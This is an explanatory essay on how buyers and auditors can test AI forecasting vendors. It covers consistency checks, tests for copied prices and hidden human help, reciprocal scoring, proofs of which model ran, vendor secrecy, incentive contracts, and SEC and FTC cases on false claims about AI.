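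The size of a gap in percentage points can also mislead. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% miss that total by ten points, as do answers of 89% and 1%. The second pair is worse because it implies both a 1% and an 11% chance of the same outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a betting measure that takes this into account, giving the first pair a score of 0.010 and the second 0.057. The paper counts a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the check on opposites for 58% of the questions taken from forecasting sites.

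Asking related questions in a single chat can hide a model's contradictions. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal gave three models groups of related questions from ForecastBench. When the questions were asked in separate chats, the models contradicted themselves in more than half of the scenarios for almost every rule tested. Within a single chat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 10% of scenarios and the smaller Gemma 4 in one of 30. A model that can see its earlier answers can easily make the next one fit. This may be why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found most models reliable on nested and mutually exclusive questions, although it also used different models and questions.

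An auditor should put each question in a new session, preferably from several accounts in case the system keeps a history for each customer. The auditor should also ask all the questions within about an hour. Otherwise, a difference between the answers might only reflect news that came out between the questions.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues compared inconsistency with Brier scores for forecasters built on eight language models. The link was strongest for conditional probabilities. On questions from forecasting sites, forecasters' errors on one of the two checks on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with their Brier scores. This was the highest of the study's 40 correlations (ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures), so luck probably raised it somewhat. But all eight correlations for these two checks were at least 0.69, which would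 be hard to explain by luck alone. The check on opposites was nearly useless as a guide to Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other.

Andrews and Sarkar found a similar link among 15 more recent models. They asked each model 14 questions, each in a separate session, about how far a share price would move the next day, and repeated this for 100 combinations of share and date. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have learned the actual share prices in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

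Better models tend to be better at many things, so these correlations don't show that consistency makes a forecaster accurate. They are most useful for choosing which of several unfamiliar systems to test further. They were measured on ordinary language models, most of them without the search tools and adjustments a vendor would add, and might be weaker among commercial products that are all fairly good.

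### Consistent and wrong

A system that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and rewording perfectly. In a more extreme case from Andrews and Sarkar, someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is entirely consistent. The invented vendor could also pass by adding a program that adjusts related answers until they are consistent.

Adjusting contradictory probabilities so that they add up to 100% helps less than one might expect, because it can improve the average score while making one of the forecasts worse. Suppose the system gives unrest a 30% chance and no unrest a 90% chance. Taking ten points off each gives 20% and 80%, which lowers (improves) the pair's average Brier score by 0.01 whether or not unrest occurs. But if there is no unrest, the first forecast's score improves from 0.09 to 0.04 while the second's worsens from 0.01 to 0.04. A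 customer who asked only the second question would then have been better served by the original forecast.

In experiments, making forecasts more consistent has not reliably made them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the rules it had corrected for, but it did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. Simply asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts removed all the measured inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast improved the Brier score by 9% and removed 82–90% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the score improved by less than 3%, so most of the gain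 came from the evidence in the reasoning rather than from making the forecasts consistent.

A vendor that knows the checks in advance can also prepare for them. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its rate of strong violations fell from 11% to 3% on that check but rose from 12.5% to 17% on the rewording check. An auditor should keep some of the rules secret and write new questions for each test.

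### Looking for hidden inputs

The same access lets an auditor test what the answers depend on. The simplest test is to ask the same question ten times. If the answers range from 8% to 25%, a subscriber who asks once gets a partly random number. The auditor also needs this range to judge the other tests, because a five-point change after rewording means little if repeating the original question can change the answer by as much. Fluri and colleagues found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in their rewording test.

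Irrelevant text should not change a forecast. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person asking, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the seven notes they tried made the answers of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, significantly less consistent. A note in which the person offered a guess but admitted knowing little about forecasting had one of the largest effects. If the vendor's system behaves the same way, a client who mentions being worried about Country A may get a different forecast from one who doesn't.

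The auditor can also ask about something that does not exist, such as whether parliament will ratify a made-up treaty. A careful system will report that it can't find the treaty. One that answers 35% and describes the negotiations is inventing its evidence, and may do the same for real but obscure events. FiveThirtyNine's developers acknowledged that their bot would give a probability even when the question was invalid.

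One user asked FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot that its developers had called superhuman, how likely China was to land on the Moon before 2050. The bot searched for sources and answered 85%. The user then asked the free version of ChatGPT the same question without any of those sources, and it gave an equally detailed analysis and the same 85%. Several other questions gave similar results, and the user saw no proof that the sources made any difference.

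That is a good reason to investigate, but it is not enough to judge the bot as a whole. FiveThirtyNine ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so both tools probably relied on much the same model. A search would add this week's news, which matters little to a question about 2050. A fairer test would use 50 questions, half of them about events of the past few days, and compare the average gap between the vendor's forecasts and the chatbot's with the average gap between two runs of the vendor's system. If the two gaps are about the same size even for the recent events, the customer is paying for little more than a chatbot.

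Copied prices are easiest to detect when the price moves. GPT-4.5's correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown could in principle come from copying or from independent agreement. To help distinguish the two, an auditor can record the vendor's forecasts every hour. If a price jumps by 15 points when there is no news and the forecast jumps too, the system probably reads the price, though both could be reacting to a report the auditor missed. On a play-money site, the auditor can rule this out by placing a bet large enough to move the price and watching whether the forecast follows. Doing this on a real-money exchange could count as market manipulation.

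Each test gives different clues about whether people help with the forecasts or the system copies them.

| Test | Human help | Copied forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a question, or sending many at once | Fifty new, researched answers within minutes rule out a person writing each one; slow answers prove nothing, because AI agents can be slow too | Identical answers may come from a stored forecast, but GPT-OSS-120B also repeated itself exactly 95% of the time |
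| Rewording | Large changes suggest that no analyst has settled on one forecast for the event | Answers that hold steady only where a market exists suggest copying |
| Irrelevant text | Little, because irrelevant numbers sway people as well | A copied price should not move |
| Invented events | Little, because an analyst and a good AI system would both object | No price exists, so the answer shows how the system copes without one |
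| Comparison with a chatbot | Large differences may come from analysts, but also from searches or instructions | A close match suggests that the vendor adds little, but both may have read the same price |
| News and price changes | Forecasts that change only in office hours suggest people at work | Following a price that the auditor moved is strong evidence; failing to follow may only mean that the system checks once a day |

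None of these tests can rule out human help entirely. An analyst might have reviewed the list of countries last week, and the system might be repeating that judgement instantly today.

### When nobody can wait for the answer

Agreement among forecasters usefully shows that an answer doesn't depend much on which forecaster one asks, but it doesn't show that the answer is accurate. Customers with a question about 2040 often take comfort in agreement like that in Alexander's trial on respiratory infections, where two AI systems gave 7% and 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Top human and AI forecasters can be wrong together, and according to Alexander, they have been every year about the speed of AI progress.

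Alexander asked the two AI systems about another distant prospect, a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave it probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. According to Astral Codex Ten, he set both forecasts aside because he thought the question was unlike those on which such systems had proved accurate. He also admitted that this was "a bad look", since he had just argued that people would trust AI forecasters too little. Both reactions are reasonable. A record on elections and interest rates is weak evidence of accuracy on an unprecedented treaty, but anyone can use that argument to dismiss an unwelcome forecast.

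#### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a more disciplined use of agreement. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two teams that cannot communicate, asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and gives larger prizes for closer predictions. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully and without bias should do the same, because the truth is the best guess at what careful people will conclude.

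The weak point is that forecasters can score well by agreeing on any answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. All three could say zero without doing any work, or repeat a figure from a quick search, and nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. They show that the careful answer becomes the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one participant will always do the work, and expects careful people to reach the same conclusion. They also discuss two other problems. Friends on opposite teams may coordinate their answers, and forecasters may ignore a rare piece of information because the other team won't have it. Large teams reduce the second problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

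Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on questions that did have answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third through a random draw. On the main measure, where lower is better, their median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. People rewarded for matching the panel were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, they did slightly worse.

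The result is evidence that the incentive works over less than a month, but it can't show that the panel would be right about 2040. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, points out that the participants predicted the answers of a separate expert panel instead of each other's, and asks whether the method works as well in other settings. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to rank 13 American policies by their effect on Covid-19 deaths. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies the government didn't choose, so the study is more a demonstration of the procedure than a test of it.

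*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios in general. For an audit of AI systems, the panel should consist of people, because two systems built on the same language model could predict each other very well by sharing its mistakes. Even with a human panel, the method rewards a vendor for agreeing with expert opinion, so a system would lose points for a real insight that the experts lack.

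#### Evidence from nearer dates

An auditor can also check whether long-range forecasters have been right so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* looks back at a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

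These scores therefore give no reason to prefer one group's view of the distant future, but the direction of the errors is useful. Forecasters who underestimated AI progress over three years may underestimate it by even more over fifteen if they haven't changed how they think about it.

The auditor can test a long-range forecast sooner by asking for forecasts about milestones. Suppose a system gives a 7% chance that respiratory infections will halve by 2040. It also gives a 25% chance that a suitable drug will enter large clinical trials by 2030, and puts the chance of halving at 22% if that happens and 2% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent, since 0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 2% = 7%. In 2030 the forecast should move to about 22% or about 2%, unless other important news has arrived by then. If it stays at 7%, the vendor's conditional forecasts had little to do with how its system works. A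 few dozen such milestones on different subjects would also let the auditor score the system's forecasts long before 2040.

### What would happen if?

The invented vendor's customers may want to know whether sending in the army would prevent unrest in Country A. An ordinary conditional forecast can mislead them. Suppose 20 out of 100 months are tense and 80 are calm, and the government deploys the army in 15 of the tense months and 5 of the calm ones. In tense months, the risk of unrest is 40% with the army and 60% without it. In calm months, it is 5% with the army and 10% without it. The army lowers the risk in both kinds of month. Yet unrest follows in 31% of the months with the army and 13% of those without it, because the government mostly deploys the army when trouble is already likely.

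A system that gives a 31% chance of unrest if the army deploys and 13% if it doesn't would be perfectly calibrated, but a government that took this as advice would keep the army at home and have more unrest. Karger and colleagues suggest asking instead what would happen if someone introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This is the causal question customers have in mind, but no outcome can settle it, because the country either deploys the army or doesn't, and we only see the result of the choice it makes.

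An AI system could try to work out the causal answer by making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team, but an AI system just needs more computing time. Alexander reports that at least one company already does something like this, and that nobody has studied how well it works.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to study the problem in Freeciv, a free version of the computer strategy game *Civilization*, in which players build up countries, trade and go to war. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play on from the same point as often as they like. They might replay a game 200 times with a peace treaty and 200 times without it. If war broke out in 30% of the games with the treaty and 50% of those without it, the treaty would have reduced the chance of war by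 about 20 percentage points, give or take ten. The researchers could then compare this effect with what an AI system had forecast.

Freeciv's world is much simpler than the real one, and language models may have read guides to playing the game. The researchers are therefore more interested in how much worse the systems do on causal questions than on ordinary ones than in how well they do overall. Alexander sees no obvious reason why that gap should change between the game and the world, but this isn't evidence that it stays the same, so even a good result in Freeciv wouldn't settle whether a system understands riots.

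### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that questions alone reveal too little. A tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and developers who know the tests can change a system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The paper also warns that the explanations language models give for their decisions often do not match how the models reached them. If the vendor's system explains that it relied on bread prices, it may have used something else.

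They distinguish four levels of access, which would give an auditor of the invented vendor the following.

| Level | What the auditor can do | What it adds here |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask questions and read the answers | The tests described so far |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as the probability of each word the model might write next | Whether "10%" was a firm answer or one of several near-ties |
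| White-box | Examine the whole model and train it further | Signs that the model remembers events used in a backtest |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, documents, data and the results of internal tests | Search logs, market prices among the inputs, analysts' edits and versions that the vendor dropped |

Casper and colleagues focused mainly on finding dangerous behaviour in general AI systems, where white-box access helps a great deal. For a forecasting vendor, the last row of the table matters more. A complete log of one day's forecasts, from the customer's question to the final number, could settle whether people or prices had shaped them, which questioning the system cannot do. Many vendors also rent their language models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so they couldn't offer white-box access to those models.

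Vendors worry that an auditor will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues point to safeguards from other fields, such as confidentiality agreements, on-site inspections, and remote connections that let auditors run tests without copying the model. An auditor could also develop a test on a mock version of the system and have the vendor run it on the real one.

### Proving which model ran

The auditor may still suspect that the vendor uses an expensive model to pass the audit's tests and a cheaper one to serve ordinary customers. Two technologies can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model.

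The first is a zero-knowledge proof. The vendor publishes a code, similar to a hash, that commits it to one exact set of model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that those weights turned this input into this output. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights, but producing it takes an enormous amount of computation. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo presented a system called zkLLM that could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, small even then, in just under 15 minutes. If a forecast needed 100 such runs, the proofs would take about a day. Methods have improved since, but proving every step of a large system's research probably still takes too much computation for routine use.

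The second technology is a secure mode built into some processors. The chip runs the program in a protected area of memory and signs a statement that identifies the program and the weights. This takes far less computation than the first technology. In 2024 tests on Nvidia's H100 chip, the secure mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever houses the machine. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server extract its secret signing keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. A vendor has that access if it keeps its own servers, but normally not if it rents them from a large cloud company.

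With either method, a vendor that rents its language model needs the model's owner to take part, because only the owner has the weights.

A valid proof shows that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. It doesn't show that the forecast is good or that the answer was absent from the training data. The input might also have contained a market price or an analyst's estimate, so the auditor needs to see the input or have the proof cover the search that produced it. The vendor could also run the model 20 times, with a valid proof for every run, and publish only the answer it preferred. To rule this out, the vendor would have to enter every run in a public log before choosing one.

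## What secrecy implies and who can demand evidence

Even the least intrusive audit needs some cooperation from the vendor, such as a sealed forecast or an old list of predictions, and many vendors refuse, some for good reasons. A refusal counts against a vendor only to the extent that skilled vendors refuse less often than unskilled ones.

### Good reasons for secrecy

Vendors that trade, or sell to traders, have the strongest case for secrecy. If an AI finds that a contract priced at 40 cents is worth 60, the discovery is valuable only until other people hear about it and buy. Publishing the method is worse, because then other traders can make the next discovery too.

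Clients need confidentiality too. A mining company that asks every week about a coup in Country A is probably planning to invest there or to leave. If the government found out, it could raise the price of a licence or harass the company's staff. Such questions can stay sensitive long after everyone knows the answers.

Vendors risk imitation because much of their advantage may consist of a few pages of instructions and a good choice of sources, added to a language model that anyone can rent. A rival could copy the instructions and sources in a week. Cassi has publicly described its scaffold anyway, so not every vendor has to keep its methods secret because of this risk.

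Finally, people can manipulate a system that makes forecasts about them. If officials in Country A knew that the system relied on bread prices and strike calls, they could censor reports of both and perhaps get cheaper loans. Publishing live forecasts can also change events, since a forecast that gives a bank run a 60% chance might start one.

### What secrecy needs to cover

These reasons protect different things, and most of them expire.

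| What the vendor has | Why it might withhold this | What it can still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Imitation, manipulation | The date of every change, and a hash of the instructions |
| Inputs | Imitation, manipulation | Whether they include market prices, other people's forecasts or analysts' edits |
| Live forecasts | Trading value, effects on events | A hash on the day, and the forecasts themselves once they expire |
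| Clients' own questions | Confidentiality | How many there were and their average score, from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement |
| Expired forecasts on standard questions | Very little | All of them, with the outcomes |

The hypothetical vendor sends the same 100 probabilities to every subscriber. By September, its July list has no trading value and doesn't reveal any client's plans or whether the system read about bread prices, so the vendor would lose almost nothing by publishing it.

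Publishing a long record does carry some risk, however. With several years of forecasts, a rival could notice that the probabilities jump whenever a certain union calls a strike, or could train a model to imitate the forecasts. The risk is greater for a fund that reuses one strategy, because its old trades may reveal it. A vendor with this concern can wait a year before publishing, or give the complete record to an accounting firm that publishes only the scores. Vendors can therefore fairly refuse to answer questions about a proprietary method, but not questions about their track record.

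### What silence tells a buyer

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers can infer poor quality from a seller's silence. Suppose five vendors' systems beat the base rate by 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Each vendor can prove its figure for free or say nothing, but cannot lie. Buyers pay in proportion to the skill they expect.

1. If every vendor is silent, buyers expect the average, 10%.
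2. The vendors with 15% and 20% can charge more by publishing, so they do. Buyers now expect 5% from the three that remain silent.
3. The vendor with 10% gains by publishing too, which lowers the expected skill of the last two to 2.5%.
4. The vendor with 5% then publishes, and buyers can infer that the only silent vendor has no skill.

The argument fails if proof is expensive, if the vendor has no evidence yet, or if buyers don't notice the silence. A new company may have only two months of forecasts. A small vendor with moderate skill may sensibly decide against a $50,000 audit, and buyers then can't distinguish its silence from that of a vendor with no skill. Buyers may also misread the evidence, for example by preferring a vendor that always says "no" because its hit rate is higher.

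Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game. One player saw a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and the other player guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. Players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, as the theory predicts. But many guessers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the players who withheld low numbers had correctly judged how the guessers would react.

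Buyers of forecasts rarely get that feedback, because a silent vendor's record may never become public. A company with an experienced purchasing department might do better than the players in a simple game, but it would still have to think to ask what is missing. According to a VoxEU column, policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

### How far a refusal should move a buyer

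Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the invented vendor predicts better than the base rate. The buyer offers a free live test, in which the vendor seals its next three monthly lists and two outside judges decide the outcomes. The vendor refuses.

The buyer now has to estimate how often each kind of vendor would refuse. Suppose 20% of skilled vendors and 60% of unskilled ones would. If 50 out of 100 vendors like this one are skilled, then 10 skilled vendors and 30 unskilled ones would refuse. Only 10 of those 40 are skilled, so the buyer's estimate of the chance that this vendor is skilled should fall from 50% to 25%.

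The answer depends heavily on the terms of the test.

| Terms of the test | Skilled vendors that refuse | Unskilled vendors that refuse | Chance of skill after a refusal, if it was 50% before | The same, if it was 80% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer may publish the live forecasts | 50% | 60% | 45% | 77% |
| The lists stay sealed until the month is over | 20% | 60% | 25% | 57% |
| The same, and the buyer signs a confidentiality agreement and pays all the costs | 5% | 60% | 8% | 25% |

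These refusal rates are invented, and a buyer should write down their own estimates before asking. With any reasonable figures, though, a refusal should be most informative once the buyer has removed the honest reasons for it.

A second refusal adds little evidence if it has the same cause as the first. If the vendor also declines to show its old forecasts, but one cautious lawyer wrote both replies, the second refusal adds almost nothing and the estimate should stay near 25%. A buyer who treated the two refusals as independent would multiply the odds by one-third twice and lower the estimate to 10%.

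Accepting the test is also evidence of skill. In the middle row, 40 of the 60 vendors that accept are skilled, so the buyer's estimate that such a vendor is skilled rises to 67% before the test begins.

### Making the vendor pay for mistakes

A buyer can also write the test into the contract by tying the vendor's fee to its score. Suppose the invented vendor's annual fee is $2 million times the amount by which its Brier score beats the base rate's. Its better system, with an advantage of 0.0225, would earn $45,000. The version that exaggerates its probabilities scores 0.01 worse than the base rate, so the vendor would owe the buyer $20,000. A vendor that knows nothing can copy the base rate and earn nothing, without harming the buyer.

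Luck would typically move this fee up or down by about $20,000, since a year of related forecasts carries only as much information as about 200 independent ones. A small company might reasonably refuse such a contract, and its refusal is weaker evidence about its skill than refusing a free test would be. It might ask for a limit on its losses, but that would encourage it to gamble by exaggerating its forecasts, since it would keep any gains while the client covered part of any large loss.

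Economists have asked whether a contract can go further and make uninformed forecasters refuse to sign. In 2011, Olszewski and Sandroni studied a simple contract in which the forecaster receives a payment, rules out one outcome, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. Suppose the question is whether an election in Country A will go to a second round. An honest expert who knows that the chance is exactly 50% will pay the penalty half the time. To attract every honest expert, the payment must therefore be at least half the penalty. A charlatan who tosses a coin to choose which outcome to rule out will also pay the penalty half the time, whatever the true odds, and so can sign without expecting to lose money.

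*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) shows that the same contract can work if an expert is someone who knows how to find out more. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of a second round is either 25% or 75%, depending on how rural voters lean. An expert can run a $3,000 poll that identifies the right case 75% of the time. The contract pays $35,000 and carries an $80,000 penalty.

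A charlatan who thinks the two cases equally likely expects to pay the penalty half the time and lose $5,000 on average, and so refuses to sign. An expert with the same beliefs can run the poll, which cuts the chance of paying the penalty to 37.5%, and so expects to gain $2,000. Experts who are fairly sure of the answer can sign without a poll.

Charlatans who are fairly sure of the outcome can also sign. One who puts the chance of a second round at 30% expects to make $11,000. This contract deters only charlatans who put the chance between about 44% and 56%. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter all charlatans, regardless of what they believe. The client also has to know roughly how useful and expensive the poll is, and the vendor has to be able to pay the penalty, whereas a start-up with little money could sign, lose and go bankrupt.

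Another way to screen vendors is to have two compete. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) proposes a contract that pays each vendor its rival's Brier score minus its own, plus a small bonus. A vendor that knows the true probabilities can expect at least the bonus. Suppose instead that a vendor knows only that Country A's risk is either 10% or 40%. Its safest forecast is 25%, which would score 0.0225 worse on average than the forecast of a rival that knew the true risk. If the bonus is 0.01, the vendor faces an expected loss in the worst case.

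The bonus has this effect only if it is below 0.0225. The paper's formula would give 0.045 here, which is too large, but the argument works with a smaller bonus.

The assumptions about the vendors are harder to fix. An uninformed vendor is assumed to judge the contract entirely by its worst case and to think that its rival might know the truth. Most companies are less cautious than that. Two uninformed vendors that give identical forecasts would both collect the bonus every time, and vendors that rent the same language model could come close to doing so. For most buyers, a fee that depends on the score is more useful. It won't keep charlatans away, but they will earn nothing by copying the base rate.

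### What regulators can demand

Regulators can demand evidence that journalists and researchers can only ask for, and two US agencies have demanded it from companies that sell AI.

In March 2024 the SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", but the SEC found that Delphia did not have the AI it described. Davis Polk's *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update March 2024* (2024) reports that Delphia admitted to SEC staff in 2021 that it had not used the data, but the SEC says the false statements continued until 2023. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts", and the SEC found both claims false or misleading.

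The SEC censured both companies and ordered them to stop. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted or denied the findings. The cases were about whether the companies used AI as they said, so the SEC did not have to decide whether their forecasts were accurate.

Under the SEC's advertising rules, registered investment advisers may not state a material fact unless they reasonably believe they can substantiate it when the SEC asks, according to the law firm Troutman (2021). Advisers who present "hypothetical performance", which includes backtests, must also have procedures to ensure that the figures are relevant to the audience's finances and goals, and must give the audience enough information to understand them (Troutman, 2022).

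FindKnowDo's *Investment Adviser Fined for Misleading Ads Based on Hypothetical Performance* describes an adviser that advertised a 2,700% return without disclosing that it came from three weeks of results in a hypothetical account. A gain of about 21% in three weeks would compound to 2,700% if it continued all year, so a short run of luck could produce the figure. Cohen's *Investment Advisers* recounts an earlier case in which the SEC fined a firm $1.9 million, partly for not disclosing that some of its stock ratings came from backtests and others were made in real time. A forecasting vendor that mixed backtests and live forecasts in one accuracy figure would mislead its customers in the same way.

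Under a policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984), a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective advertising claim, such as an accuracy figure, before it publishes the claim. A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must already have tests that prove it. Evidence it gathers later may persuade the FTC to drop a case or issue a narrower order, but does not cancel the violation. A vendor that advertises "90% accuracy" in January and runs its first backtest in March has broken the rule, even if the backtest confirms the figure.

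The FTC used this principle against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, independent tests on general text found the tool 53% accurate, and the company had trained the underlying model only to classify academic writing. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has reliable evidence at the time. The company must also keep that evidence, email its customers about the order and report on its compliance for four years.

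An AI-text detector is much easier to test than a forecaster, because the tester already knows who wrote each text. *Crowell & Moring's FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims (2025)* notes that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing, but will probably require information about both testing and training. A vendor of unrest forecasts cannot yet be sure whether the FTC would accept a backtest.

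Both agencies have remained active in 2026, mostly against cruder deception. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegations that they falsely claimed to offer an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, reports an SEC lawsuit over a crypto platform whose AI trading signals allegedly never existed. The SEC says the people behind the platform took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors.

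The FTC has also proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the agency warns companies against steering a model's output to comply with state laws. The proposal has little to do with vendors' accuracy claims. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, want the agency to withdraw it and focus on protecting consumers.

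Similar duties apply in Europe. Britain's advertising code requires companies to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices lets courts and authorities require traders to prove factual claims, but it protects consumers, not business customers.

### What the rules leave out

The more precise a claim is, the more a regulator can do about it. US law does not require companies to substantiate "puffery", which the advertisers' association ANA (2024) defines as obvious exaggeration and other claims that nobody can measure. A vendor needs evidence for "90% accuracy" but probably not for "see tomorrow's risks today". It can therefore reduce its legal risk by making vaguer claims, which are also harder for customers to check.

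People who give free predictions are mostly outside these rules. Someone who posts each week that a crash is coming, and sells nothing, is not advertising a product. The SEC's marketing rule applies only to registered investment advisers, and publishers of general newsletters usually don't have to register. According to RIA Compliance Consultants, the SEC does not count market commentary or educational material as advertising, even when it comes from a registered adviser. The invented vendor sells the same unrest forecasts to every subscriber, so it is probably not an investment adviser.

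A vendor may also never hear from a regulator. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026 (SEC, 2026). EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports the enforcement chief as saying that the agency is examining what AI companies disclose, but that concerns the companies' investors rather than the people who buy their forecasts. The FTC normally asks for evidence in private, so customers can't infer from the lack of a public case that anyone has checked a claim. A buyer who wants proof will usually have to make it a condition of the contract.

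### Is a good record enough?

Suppose the invented vendor publishes a complete and excellent record but will not explain how its system works. The record would be enough for some buyers. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. By the same reasoning, a customer needs to know how often the vendor is right, and by how much, while an explanation may only make a poor forecast more persuasive. The argument is stronger for language models because their explanations are often unreliable.

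The opposing view is that a record covers only the conditions in which the vendor earned it. The economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that a statistical pattern can break down when a government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. An explanation can help outsiders spot such limits. Workado's detector might have had a good record on academic essays, but anyone who knew that the company had trained it only on academic writing would have had reason to doubt it on blog posts. With a list of the queries behind Google Flu Trends, outsiders might have seen its weakness before the 2009 pandemic.

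The two views lead to different advice when conditions change. Suppose the government of Country A shuts down social media in August. A buyer who trusts records would keep scoring the forecasts, giving more weight to the newest months, and would switch to a simple benchmark if the vendor lost its lead. But if it takes nearly a year and a half of forecasts to confirm the vendor's advantage, it may take about as long to notice its loss, and longer if the vendor has lost it in only one country.

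A buyer who wants explanations would ask whether the system relied on social media. If it did, the buyer would stop trusting its forecasts for Country A before they caused any losses. But this could be a mistake, because an AI system with web access might use radio reports and local newspapers instead.

The record of past forecasts contains some evidence about how well a system adapts. Whitmeyer and Zhang cite research on forecasting tournaments in which people who revised their forecasts more often looked at more information and became more accurate over time, even though their first forecasts were no better than other people's. With dated forecasts, an auditor can check how the vendor's probabilities moved after earlier shocks, such as a coup or a newspaper closure, and whether the changes improved its scores, without seeing the vendor's method.

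How much explanation a buyer should insist on depends on the decision. An insurer that sets prices for 100 countries can rely mainly on the system's track record, since it makes many similar decisions and can correct its prices as the predictions are scored. A company deciding whether to leave staff in Country A may get only one chance to be right. It should at least find out what kinds of sources the system uses and have the vendor agree in advance to report the loss of any important one.
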